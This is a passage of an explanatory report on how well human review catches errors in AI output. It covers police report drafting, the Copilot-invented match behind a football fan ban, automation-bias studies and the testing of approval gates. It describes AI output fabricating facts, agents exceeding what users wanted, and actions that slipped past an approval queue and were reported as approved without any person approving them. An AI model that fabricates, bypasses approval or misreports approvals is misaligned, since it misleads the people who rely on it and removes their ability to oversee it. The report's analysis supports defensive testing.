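Suppose a signed report states that a driver admitted drinking, but the recording contains only a "yeah" while the officer was talking. If the admission is in the first draft, the software probably introduced it and the officer failed to remove it. Otherwise, someone added it later. Anyone checking the report would need the recording to discover that the admission was false and the first draft to tell which of these happened.

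A third possibility is that the officer typed "admitted drinking" into the notes that Draft One takes before it writes. The first draft would then contain the admission even though the officer was its source. Draft One records whether the officer supplied notes but does not store them. A department that meets California's requirements could therefore blame the software for an officer's mistake.

The table compares what an investigator would need with what California's law requires and what Axon's guide describes.

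| Record | What it helps establish | Required by SB 524? | Kept by Draft One? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source recording | What people said | The agency must identify it; the section sets no period for keeping it | The audit trail identifies it |
| Officer's notes | Which facts the officer supplied | No | No |
| First draft | What the software wrote | Yes | Optional, off by default |
| Edits | Who changed what, and in which order | No | No |
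| Model version and settings | Which other reports may share a fault, and which safeguards were on | Program name only | Changes to settings, but no model version among the listed entries |
| Signer | Who accepted the report | Yes | Yes |
| Times of drafting and signing | How long the officer had to check it | No | The audit trail records both events |

The times when the software produced the draft and the officer signed it can reveal a cursory review. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word draft takes about 100 seconds to read once. An officer who signs it after 30 seconds has almost certainly not read it all, let alone compared it with the recording. A longer gap is only weak evidence of a careful review, since the officer may have been doing something else.

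The records also need a shared report number so that an investigator can match the first draft to the final report. When an officer pastes a narrative into another company's records system, the first draft stays with Axon and the final report is stored in the other system. The department should keep the recording for as long as it keeps the report. If it deletes the recording after two years and keeps the report for ten, an investigator in year three could see that the officer had changed "yeah" to "admitted drinking", but couldn't check whether the change was accurate.

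## Checking a safety conclusion that rests on AI output

Software can stop a police report when it needs a signature, and equipment can reject a command, but a safety conclusion may never reach a point where software can stop it. It takes effect as soon as people believe it. If the reactor's shift supervisor tells a colleague that it is safe to continue, the colleague may cancel a measurement straight away, without a server checking how old the estimate is.

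Summaries can remove the number as well as its labels. An estimate of 182 °C may become "no temperature concerns" on a slide, leaving readers no figure to compare with a thermometer reading.

An organisation can still block a conclusion at the stage where it takes formal effect, such as when a permit or certificate is issued, but only if someone checks the claims behind it at that stage.

### The match that never took place

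On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. Three weeks earlier, the city's safety advisory group, through which the council, the police and others advise on event safety, had decided to bar them. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, mainly because of disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force later gave the group a written report, which stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

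Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, traced the error in a letter to the MPs investigating the ban. An intelligence manager had asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, when Maccabi last played in the UK. The manager emailed the answer to the silver commander, who drew up the tactical plan under a gold commander responsible for strategy. The table combines this account with those in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026), and *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026).

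| Date in 2025 | Where the AI output went | Decision about away fans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | The intelligence manager emails Copilot's answer to the silver commander, who notes it in the tactical plan | The force is planning for them to attend |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager repeats it at the first gold meeting | No change |
| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter about Amsterdam that includes claims from an AI search | The force has told the group that it prefers no away fans |
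| 16 October | The police briefing to the group omits the false match | The group decides on the ban |
| 24 October | The written report to the group includes the false match | The group reconsiders, and the ban stays |

The false match therefore reached the group eight days after it had decided on the ban. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct, said the 24 October report "underpinned" the decision. Given the dates, the report can only have supported the decision to keep the ban. That was still important, because the group's chair intended to use the report to reconsider the question from scratch.

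### The checks that nobody made

Anyone who looked up the fixture would have found the error in minutes, but Copilot's answer passed through an email, a plan, a meeting and a report over seven weeks. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on its information.

The force had a process for assessing information that might have helped. Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, its football lead, explained in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that information can be anything available to the police, whereas intelligence has been through an assessment that makes it fit to act on. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. But the false match came from an intelligence manager, so sending it back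 to the same team would have helped only if someone there had consulted a different source.

The advisory group also missed the problem. Its chair asked the police for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Yet the Home Affairs Committee found that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it later had to ask for more justification. Dutch official reports on the Amsterdam disorder were already available for comparison.

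Responsibility for the decision was also divided. The police made the recommendation, the group gave the advice, and the council was responsible for the match's safety certificate. The region's elected police commissioner told MPs that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police", although the committee found that the force's input had been the main reason for the ban. Each body could assume that another had done the checking, as with the beamline motor that moved without approval.

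In one outside check, the national football policing unit reviewed the force's intelligence and decision-making at the force's request. The review is dated 21 October, two days before the date on the written report, so it could not have covered the final text.

### From "social media scraping" to Copilot

MPs waited six weeks for a correct account of where the false match came from. On 1 December, an MP asked Guildford whether it came from an AI search. He denied it and blamed "social media scraping". According to The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*, he also stood by the document's main points.

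On 6 January he told the MPs that the force did not use AI. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he said an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled" earlier matches. He learned about the Copilot search on 9 January and wrote to correct his evidence on 12 January. One of the people Cooke interviewed had already called the error "an AI hallucination".

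The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, but it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier and others in the force knew the answer by 6 January. A note beside the claim reading "Copilot, 5 September, not checked" would have answered the MPs' question at once and given the silver commander a reason to look up the match.

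A ban on AI would not necessarily have prevented the search. The force was considering AI at the time but had not authorised it, according to the Commons debate in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026).

In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

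### How much the false match mattered

The false match probably mattered little on its own. It was the first of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the written report, and the only one he attributed to AI. The other seven concerned Amsterdam and were much more relevant to whether Maccabi's fans were dangerous.

For example, the report stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force had read official Dutch reports that said the same. The report also claimed that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but the force's own records gave about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called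 the figure a "professional assumption".

Nobody can establish exactly what the Dutch commanders said, because the force did not record the online meeting on 1 October. Wilkinson took notes by hand, wrote them up in an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. Guildford agreed that the meeting was the "tipping point" in the decision to recommend a ban.

AI may have contributed more than Cooke's list suggests. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some were in the letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. The committee did not specify which claims came from Copilot, so we cannot tell how far they influenced the group.

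Both inquiries put more weight on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The force also sought little evidence that might have challenged its view. It asked only the Dutch police about Maccabi's fans, although the team had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. It did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community directly before the ban.

Still, the force was right that the match was high-risk. It had strong intelligence of local tension, including a call for people to "arm themselves". The evidence supported the claim that disorder was likely, but not the claim that Maccabi's fans posed a unique danger to Muslim communities. It was a separate question whether a ban was the only workable response, since police can also separate visiting fans from home fans and residents. The recommendation combined all three claims, so the sound one could easily make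 the others seem more credible.

The inspectorate's full report, published in September 2026, called for quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommended guidance telling members of advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify anything it generates. These measures are useful, but the claims that need checking are those the conclusion depends on, whether a person or AI wrote them. A force that verified only its AI-generated claims could still have reported that Maccabi fans threw people into the river if an officer had misread the Dutch account.

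### Safety decisions and nuclear paperwork

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models in industrial plants "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own.

The warning covers only physical safety in operational technology, so it would not have applied to a football match. It does not exclude every kind of model, since the agencies list "maintaining a known safe state" among the tasks for small predictive models in local controllers. It also leaves open who may write the first draft. A plant could let a language model write "safe to continue", have a manager sign it unread, and claim that a person made the decision.

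AI drafting could happen on a much larger scale in nuclear power, because anyone applying to build or run a reactor has to argue in long reports that it is safe. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI tools to help produce these reports. The software assembles drafts from existing engineering and safety documents, and people then check and refine the drafts. Supporters hope to shorten licensing by automating this compilation.

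US nuclear rules, as they stood in 2025, made the applicant responsible for the result however it was written. The applicant had to give the regulator information that was complete and accurate in all material respects. Someone other than the original designer had to check safety-related designs, although that person could belong to the same organisation. A presidential order in May 2025 told the regulator to revise its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

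In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, opposed this use of AI. It argued that licensing is a process of reasoning about safety, and that treating it as paperwork misses its purpose. It also warned that language models can introduce subtle errors into technical documents, and that training them on nuclear data could expose sensitive information.

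The usual safeguard, having engineers review every draft and remain responsible for it, is weaker for the safety argument than for descriptive passages, such as the dimensions of a vessel, which an engineer can compare with a drawing. An engineer who works out how a cooling system could fail may discover a fault that nobody had considered, while one who edits a fluent account of known faults has less reason to look for others. A developer could therefore let the model compile descriptions, with each figure linked to its source, and have engineers write the hazard analysis and conclusions. That would save less time, but engineers would still do the work most likely to reveal a danger.

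### Checking the claims one at a time

The same procedure can serve for a nuclear report, a police recommendation or a handover note:

1. Split the conclusion into the claims that must all be true for it to hold. Start from the known hazards, because a list taken from the draft will omit whatever the draft omits.
2. Trace each claim to its original source. Confirm that the source exists, that it is recent enough, and that it supports the claim as worded.
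3. Count sources, not mentions. Several summaries of one source add nothing to its reliability.
4. Record missing evidence as missing. "We found no record of a fault" is different from "there is no fault".
5. Have someone outside the drafting chain repeat the important checks and sign. This person needs access to the sources and the authority to refuse.

Each part of the second step catches a different error. The West Ham match had no genuine source. The claim about the river had one, but the source reported nearly the opposite. Checking that information is current would catch a statement that was once true but is now out of date, such as a temperature that was correct an hour ago.

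The rule on counting sources matters because readers can mistake repetition for confirmation. If each source has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that three independent sources are all wrong is 0.1 per cent, but it is still 10 per cent if two of them copied the first. By late October the false match was in an email, the tactical plan and the written report, all of which traced back to one Copilot search.

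Missing evidence is easy to overlook because drafts rarely have a place for it. If Guildford's account of the first search was right, the football intelligence systems contained no earlier match in the UK. The report could have included "no earlier UK match found", which was less informative than Copilot's answer but not false. The police also told the advisory group that Jewish groups had raised concerns, when they had consulted only a national Jewish security charity. They could have added "local Jewish community not yet consulted" so that the group knew what it still needed to find out.

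An eight- or nine-page report might contain 100 factual claims, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. A checker with less time should begin with the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false. The Amsterdam claims would therefore come first and the West Ham match near the end. But if the checker finds a false claim, however minor, every other claim from the same source needs checking too. Looking up the West Ham match could have led someone to the rest of Copilot's output.

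### "Safe to continue"

In the hypothetical plant, a language model now drafts the handover note from the log, emails and maintenance records. At 14:10 it writes, "Temperature 182 °C, cooling pump inspected, no shutdown faults, feed steady. Safe to continue." An engineer from outside that shift checks the note before the next shift relies on it.

| Claim | Evidence behind the draft | What the engineer finds | Result |
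|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor is below 190 °C | 182 °C in the log, an email and the previous note | All three repeat one AI estimate; the separate thermometer read 184 °C at 14:08 | Supported by the thermometer |
| Cooling is working | An inspection record | The record is for the spare pump; the flow meter showed normal cooling at 14:08 | Supported by the flow meter |
| The emergency shutdown will work | No fault reports | Nobody has recorded the test that was due last week | Unknown |
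| The feed will stay steady for the whole shift | This morning's production schedule | A newer schedule raises the feed at 16:00 | False after 16:00 |

The draft's first two claims are true, but it supports them with poor evidence: an estimate too old to pass the plant's age test and an inspection of the wrong pump. The engineer can still accept both because independent instruments support them, but the other two claims prevent the engineer from signing. Asking the model to check its own note would probably not have revealed the new schedule or the missing test if the model had searched the same files again.

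The reactor keeps running even if the engineer refuses to sign the note, so the plant needs to decide in advance what happens when a claim is unsupported. Here the rule might be to stop the feed and test the shutdown within half an hour. The engineer should not accept "no faults reported" in place of the test, because an absence of alarms can mean that the alarm system has failed, as it did in the 2003 blackout.

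If the shutdown passes its test at 14:40, the engineer takes new readings and signs a narrower conclusion: "Safe to continue at the present feed rate until 16:00, based on the separate thermometer, the cooling flow meter and today's shutdown test." The note also lists the events that would cancel this conclusion sooner, such as a cooling alarm. Anyone who wants to run past 16:00 has to ask for a new check that accounts for the higher feed rate.

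The plant cannot stop the outgoing supervisor from telling the next shift that everything is fine, but it can limit what people do because of that remark. For instance, the maintenance program could prevent an inspection from being postponed unless someone enters the number of a signed note that is still valid and covers that inspection. This note would not qualify, because it does not cover the condition of the vessel's walls.

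## Making human review catch errors

A signature on a note, a report or a command prevents harm only if the person signing notices errors. Researchers can measure how often people notice by planting errors in AI output and counting how many reviewers correct.

### Doctors and flawed draft replies

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area handle 18 simulated patient messages. Each message came with an AI-written draft reply, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening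 complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four flawed AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use.

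Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least 20 per cent must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the facts. Draft One's minimum-change rule for police reports has the same weakness.

The experiment had no group of doctors writing replies without drafts, so it doesn't show whether the drafts led to more mistakes. No real patient was waiting for an answer, which may have made the doctors less careful. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, and errors in a working clinic may be much rarer. The researchers suggested that the doctors' attention had slipped because most of the drafts were sound. If so, rarer errors would be even easier to miss.

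### Training, experience and realistic tasks

Teaching people about AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

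The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70 per cent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not help enough to prevent the gap.

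Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

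In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI model's estimates. The model improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right alone accepted inaccurate advice and got the answer wrong. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger. The 7 per cent counts only correct judgements that bad advice overturned, so it is not comparable with the two-thirds that Biro's doctors missed.

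*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks that matched their own work, and studies that did find the bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Five of the nine studies that found the bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

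*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy task, the West Point participants' odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower than the public's, after adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. Familiarity with AI made no detectable difference.

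Given these results, a figure from online volunteers can't safely be applied to a control room. But the doctors in Biro's experiment and in the Pakistani trial were also specialists doing something close to their normal work, and flawed output misled many of them. Expertise and a stake in the result probably reduce automation bias, but each workplace would have to measure by how much.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

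The doctors in Biro's study reviewed 18 drafts each, but someone supervising a coding agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

A high approval rate alone does not prove careless review, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of them, while someone who never reads the prompts approves 100 per cent. A third reviewer, who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones, looks strictest because their approval rate is only 97 per cent.

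A better measure is how often people refuse a request known to be dangerous. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses another AI model to check commands, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

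The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval becoming a habit, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison favouring that check. The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a file would not have harmed their own projects, so developers at work may well do better than 13.6 per cent. Even so, a plant that relies on someone clicking "approve" dozens of times per shift should not assume the clicks offer much protection.

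Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. Users were much more critical when the agent presented a whole plan, rejecting 39 per cent. Some rejections will have been matters of taste, but they suggest that people do read requests that are infrequent and explain what the agent is trying to do.

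### Twice as much code, with less human review

Evidence from a mid-sized software company seems to support the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Proposed changes per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

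Human review did not keep up with the number of changes, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total had also tripled, roughly nine times as many changes went without human review as before. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

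Despite this, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or many of the missing human reviews may never have caught much.

A third possibility is that reverts are a poor measure of harm. A developer reverts a change only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo it. He et al. caution that revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, and they conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They also could not assign AI use at random, so changes the company labelled as AI-written may have been safer than average to begin with.

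The study is therefore a reasonable argument against requiring a person to read every code change, at least where faulty changes are easy to undo. It gives less support for dropping review of medical letters or reactor commands, because nobody can undo treatment a patient has already received or the addition of material to a reactor vessel.

### The arithmetic of 400 drafts

Suppose an AI tool at a hospital drafts 400 letters a day, and staff spend two minutes reviewing each one. If 5 per cent of the drafts are wrong, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of those 20 errors stop 12 flawed letters a day and let 8 through.

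The hospital then installs a better model that gets only 1 per cent of drafts wrong, or 4 a day. Because the staff now rarely find an error, they read less carefully and catch only 20 per cent of the flawed drafts. On average they stop 0.8 a day and let 3.2 through.

| Situation | Flawed drafts | Caught by reviewers | Sent out | Daily review time | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
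| 5% wrong, 60% caught | 20 | 12 | 8 | 13 h 20 min | 1 h 7 min |
| 1% wrong, 20% caught | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 13 h 20 min | 16 h 40 min |
| 1% wrong, no review | 4 | 0 | 4 | None | Not applicable |
| 1% wrong, 40 riskiest drafts reviewed for 10 minutes each | 4, of which 3 are among the 40 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 6 h 40 min | 3 h 42 min |

Patients are better off with the new model because 3 flawed letters go out instead of 8, even though the reviewers have become worse. The model accounts for nearly all of the improvement, so a manager would be wrong to credit the low error rate to careful reviewers. Staff now spend a total of more than 13 hours a day on review, which prevents fewer than one flawed letter a day.

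Whether the 13 hours are worthwhile depends on the errors. Over a 30-day month the reviewers would still stop 24 flawed letters, which could easily justify the work if some of the letters overlooked a blood clot, but not if the only errors were spelling mistakes. The two-minute estimate may also be too optimistic. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports researchers' finding that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

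The last row assumes that software can pick out the 40 riskiest drafts, that these include three of the four errors, and that reviewers with ten minutes for each draft catch 60 per cent of the errors in them. Reviewing only these drafts catches more than twice as many errors as reviewing everything, in half the time. Even if the 40 drafts contained only a third of the errors, the hospital would catch as many as it did by reviewing all 400. A random selection would contain only about a tenth of them, so the hospital needs evidence that its software does considerably better than chance.

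### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The method with the most direct experimental support is asking reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. The drawback is that reviewers have to do the task themselves. A doctor who writes a reply before opening the AI draft saves no time, but an operator needs only a few seconds to note the reading on a separate thermometer before the screen shows the model's estimate.

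Reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer, because they may otherwise drift towards it. Rosbach and colleagues found that the model's figure influenced the pathology experts' final estimates nearly as much as their own earlier figures did. Averaging the two is often sensible when both are roughly right, but not when a sensor is faulty. If the operator writes down 195 °C and the model estimates 182 °C, the plant should find out why they differ rather than settle on 188 °C.

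There is good but indirect evidence that showing the source beside the claim helps reviewers catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when they make checking the AI's answer easy compared with doing the task alone. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to the AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

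The form of an explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats in radiology. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions. However, any explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so a reviewer still needs the original letter, recording or instrument reading as independent evidence.

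Showing reviewers the source evidence isn't always enough. The doctors in Biro's study had the patient's message as well as the draft, yet only five of the 20 noticed that the child's symptoms indicated ketoacidosis. A fluent reply about stomach viruses doesn't direct the reader to the symptom it ignores. To help reviewers catch omissions, a better display might list each symptom in the message and prompt them to find where the reply addresses it.

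Requiring a stated reason is harder to assess, because none of these experiments tested it. The closest evidence is a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Software that asks for a reason only when someone rejects an output could therefore let more errors through. It should also ask for a reason on acceptance, and the question should be specific. "Which instrument did you compare this with, and what did it read?" is harder to answer without looking than "Why do you approve?"

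A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. In the first version of the hospital example, two people who each catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent if they missed errors independently, and about 3 flawed letters would go out instead of 8. Review time would double to nearly 27 hours if both read every draft. In practice, both will tend to miss the same subtle errors, and each may read less carefully because the other is also checking.

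A second check can add little. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of those it had allowed. Using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A second reviewer is more likely to be worth adding if they work from different evidence and cannot see the first reviewer's verdict.

Evidence from several sources supports reviewing fewer, better-chosen outputs. The decline over Anthropic's test sessions suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less effective, and the Swedish breast-screening trial showed that an AI risk score can direct a second reader to the scans that need one. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit those within the user's project, without any check, partly because users can inspect the edits through version control. The checking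 model reviews most other actions, and users step in mainly when it repeatedly blocks the agent.

This approach fails if the selection is wrong, because nobody will review what it lets through. In tests on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, an earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

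For the reactor, the best combination is probably a few approvals, each requiring an independent reading before the estimate appears. The plant already lets small reductions in feed go through automatically, so an operator might see only three or four requests per shift, all to raise the feed. Reviewing each for three minutes would take less than a quarter of an hour per shift. But an estimate close to the 190 °C limit is usable for less than three minutes, so the operator can review those requests properly only if the plant provides fresher data or waits for the reactor to cool.

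### The European Union's oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

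These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The Act requires that overseers be able to override the output, as review in the strict sense demands, but it does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a much weaker protection than the ability to override. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning to use and question AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

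## Testing the barriers and correcting what gets through

The power to reject an output protects people only if a rejection stops the output. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a queue where AI agents could prepare actions they had no permission to decide on, but a person had to approve them. An audit found ways around the queue. Some scripts kept running when a component they needed was missing, and some commands ran without the validation the queue was meant to enforce. The system could report an action as approved even though it had bypassed the person.

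Another of Jarmak's safeguards failed in a similar way. A hook, a small program that runs automatically before an action, blocked anyone from changing the code without proof of a fault. It stopped blocking changes when a program it relied on was missing from the computer.

These faults come from one engineer's systems, so they don't show how common such failures are. But ordinary use would probably not reveal a safeguard that fails only when a component is missing, because the component is usually there. To find such a fault, someone has to remove the component and check whether the safeguard still works.

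### Trying to get past the gate

Jarmak recommends testing an approval step as a failure experiment. Testers try every answer a person could give, then take away each thing the step depends on. They also check whether an old approval or another route can trigger the same action. The table applies these tests to the invented reactor, where the production program requests 10 per cent more feed.

| Test | Correct result | Fault it could expose |
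|---|---|---|
| Approve a valid request | Both pumps change once | The gate blocks everything |
| Reject the request | Neither pump changes | The software only records the click |
| Edit 10 per cent to 5 | New checks, then the smaller change | The original command runs |
| Cancel after approval | Neither pump changes | The screen shows "cancelled" but the command stays in the queue |
| Give no answer | The request expires | Silence counts as approval |
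| Disconnect the separate thermometer | The server blocks the command and gives the reason | A missing reading becomes zero |
| Stop the approval service | The server blocks the command | A script carries on without it |
| Resend a used approval | The server refuses it | One approval works twice |
| Send the command from another program | The controller refuses it | A second route bypasses the gate |

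The tests should include requests that are meant to succeed, because a gate that is disconnected from the pumps would pass every test in which the pumps should stay unchanged. Each time, testers should check the pumps' power and the controller's own log, since an agent's report can be wrong. They should also wait until the queue is empty, in case a rejected command runs late. To see whether a medical draft got through, they would check the patient record, the outgoing letters and the data extracts.

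Users sometimes close a session before a command finishes. Du and colleagues advise that software may discard the late notification but must keep the record of the request, any cancellation and the eventual outcome. Testers can close a session halfway through a command and check that this record survives.

These tests are dangerous on live equipment, because if the gate is faulty, the equipment will carry out the command that the tester rejected. Jarmak therefore advises running them in a contained environment. The plant could connect the server to a simulated controller. The simulation may lack a connection that the real plant has, so engineers still need to compare the accounts and network connections of the two systems.

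Removing an input can produce a wrong answer instead of an obvious failure. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes a program that had to find 600 kW of capacity across two data centres. One had 400 kW available and the other's record was missing. An ordinary version treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kW. A version written to a stricter specification returned "insufficient evidence" and named the site. When the record did contain a zero, both versions correctly reported the shortage. Testers need to try both cases, because a program that stopped at every zero would also be faulty.

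Song also proposes two automated tests of an approval step, which can run whenever developers change the software. One checks that the system saves its state and halts before the action has any effect. The other resumes from that state, once with a simulated approval and once with a simulated rejection, and checks that the system follows each decision. These tests could find a fault introduced by an update the same day, whereas an annual audit could take months. They don't cover other routes to the equipment, so they can't replace the wider experiment.

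Fixed code usually gives the same result each time, but a language model may not. For safety rules, Song requires a system to be tested on each case three to five times and to pass every time. Even five passes on one case are weak evidence, because a system that failed 45 per cent of the time would still pass all five about one time in 20.

Software tests also don't test the human reviewer. Jarmak uses four conditions for effective oversight from a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024): the overseer must be able to change the outcome, see the relevant evidence, decide freely and be prepared for the task. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers what risk they think they are checking for, then comparing their answers with what the system does. For example, an operator who believes the server has already checked the temperature may look only at the pump settings.

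### How many planted errors are enough

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors in the outputs they check. When natural errors are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough of them to measure detection reliably. In one of Jarmak's examples, a sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

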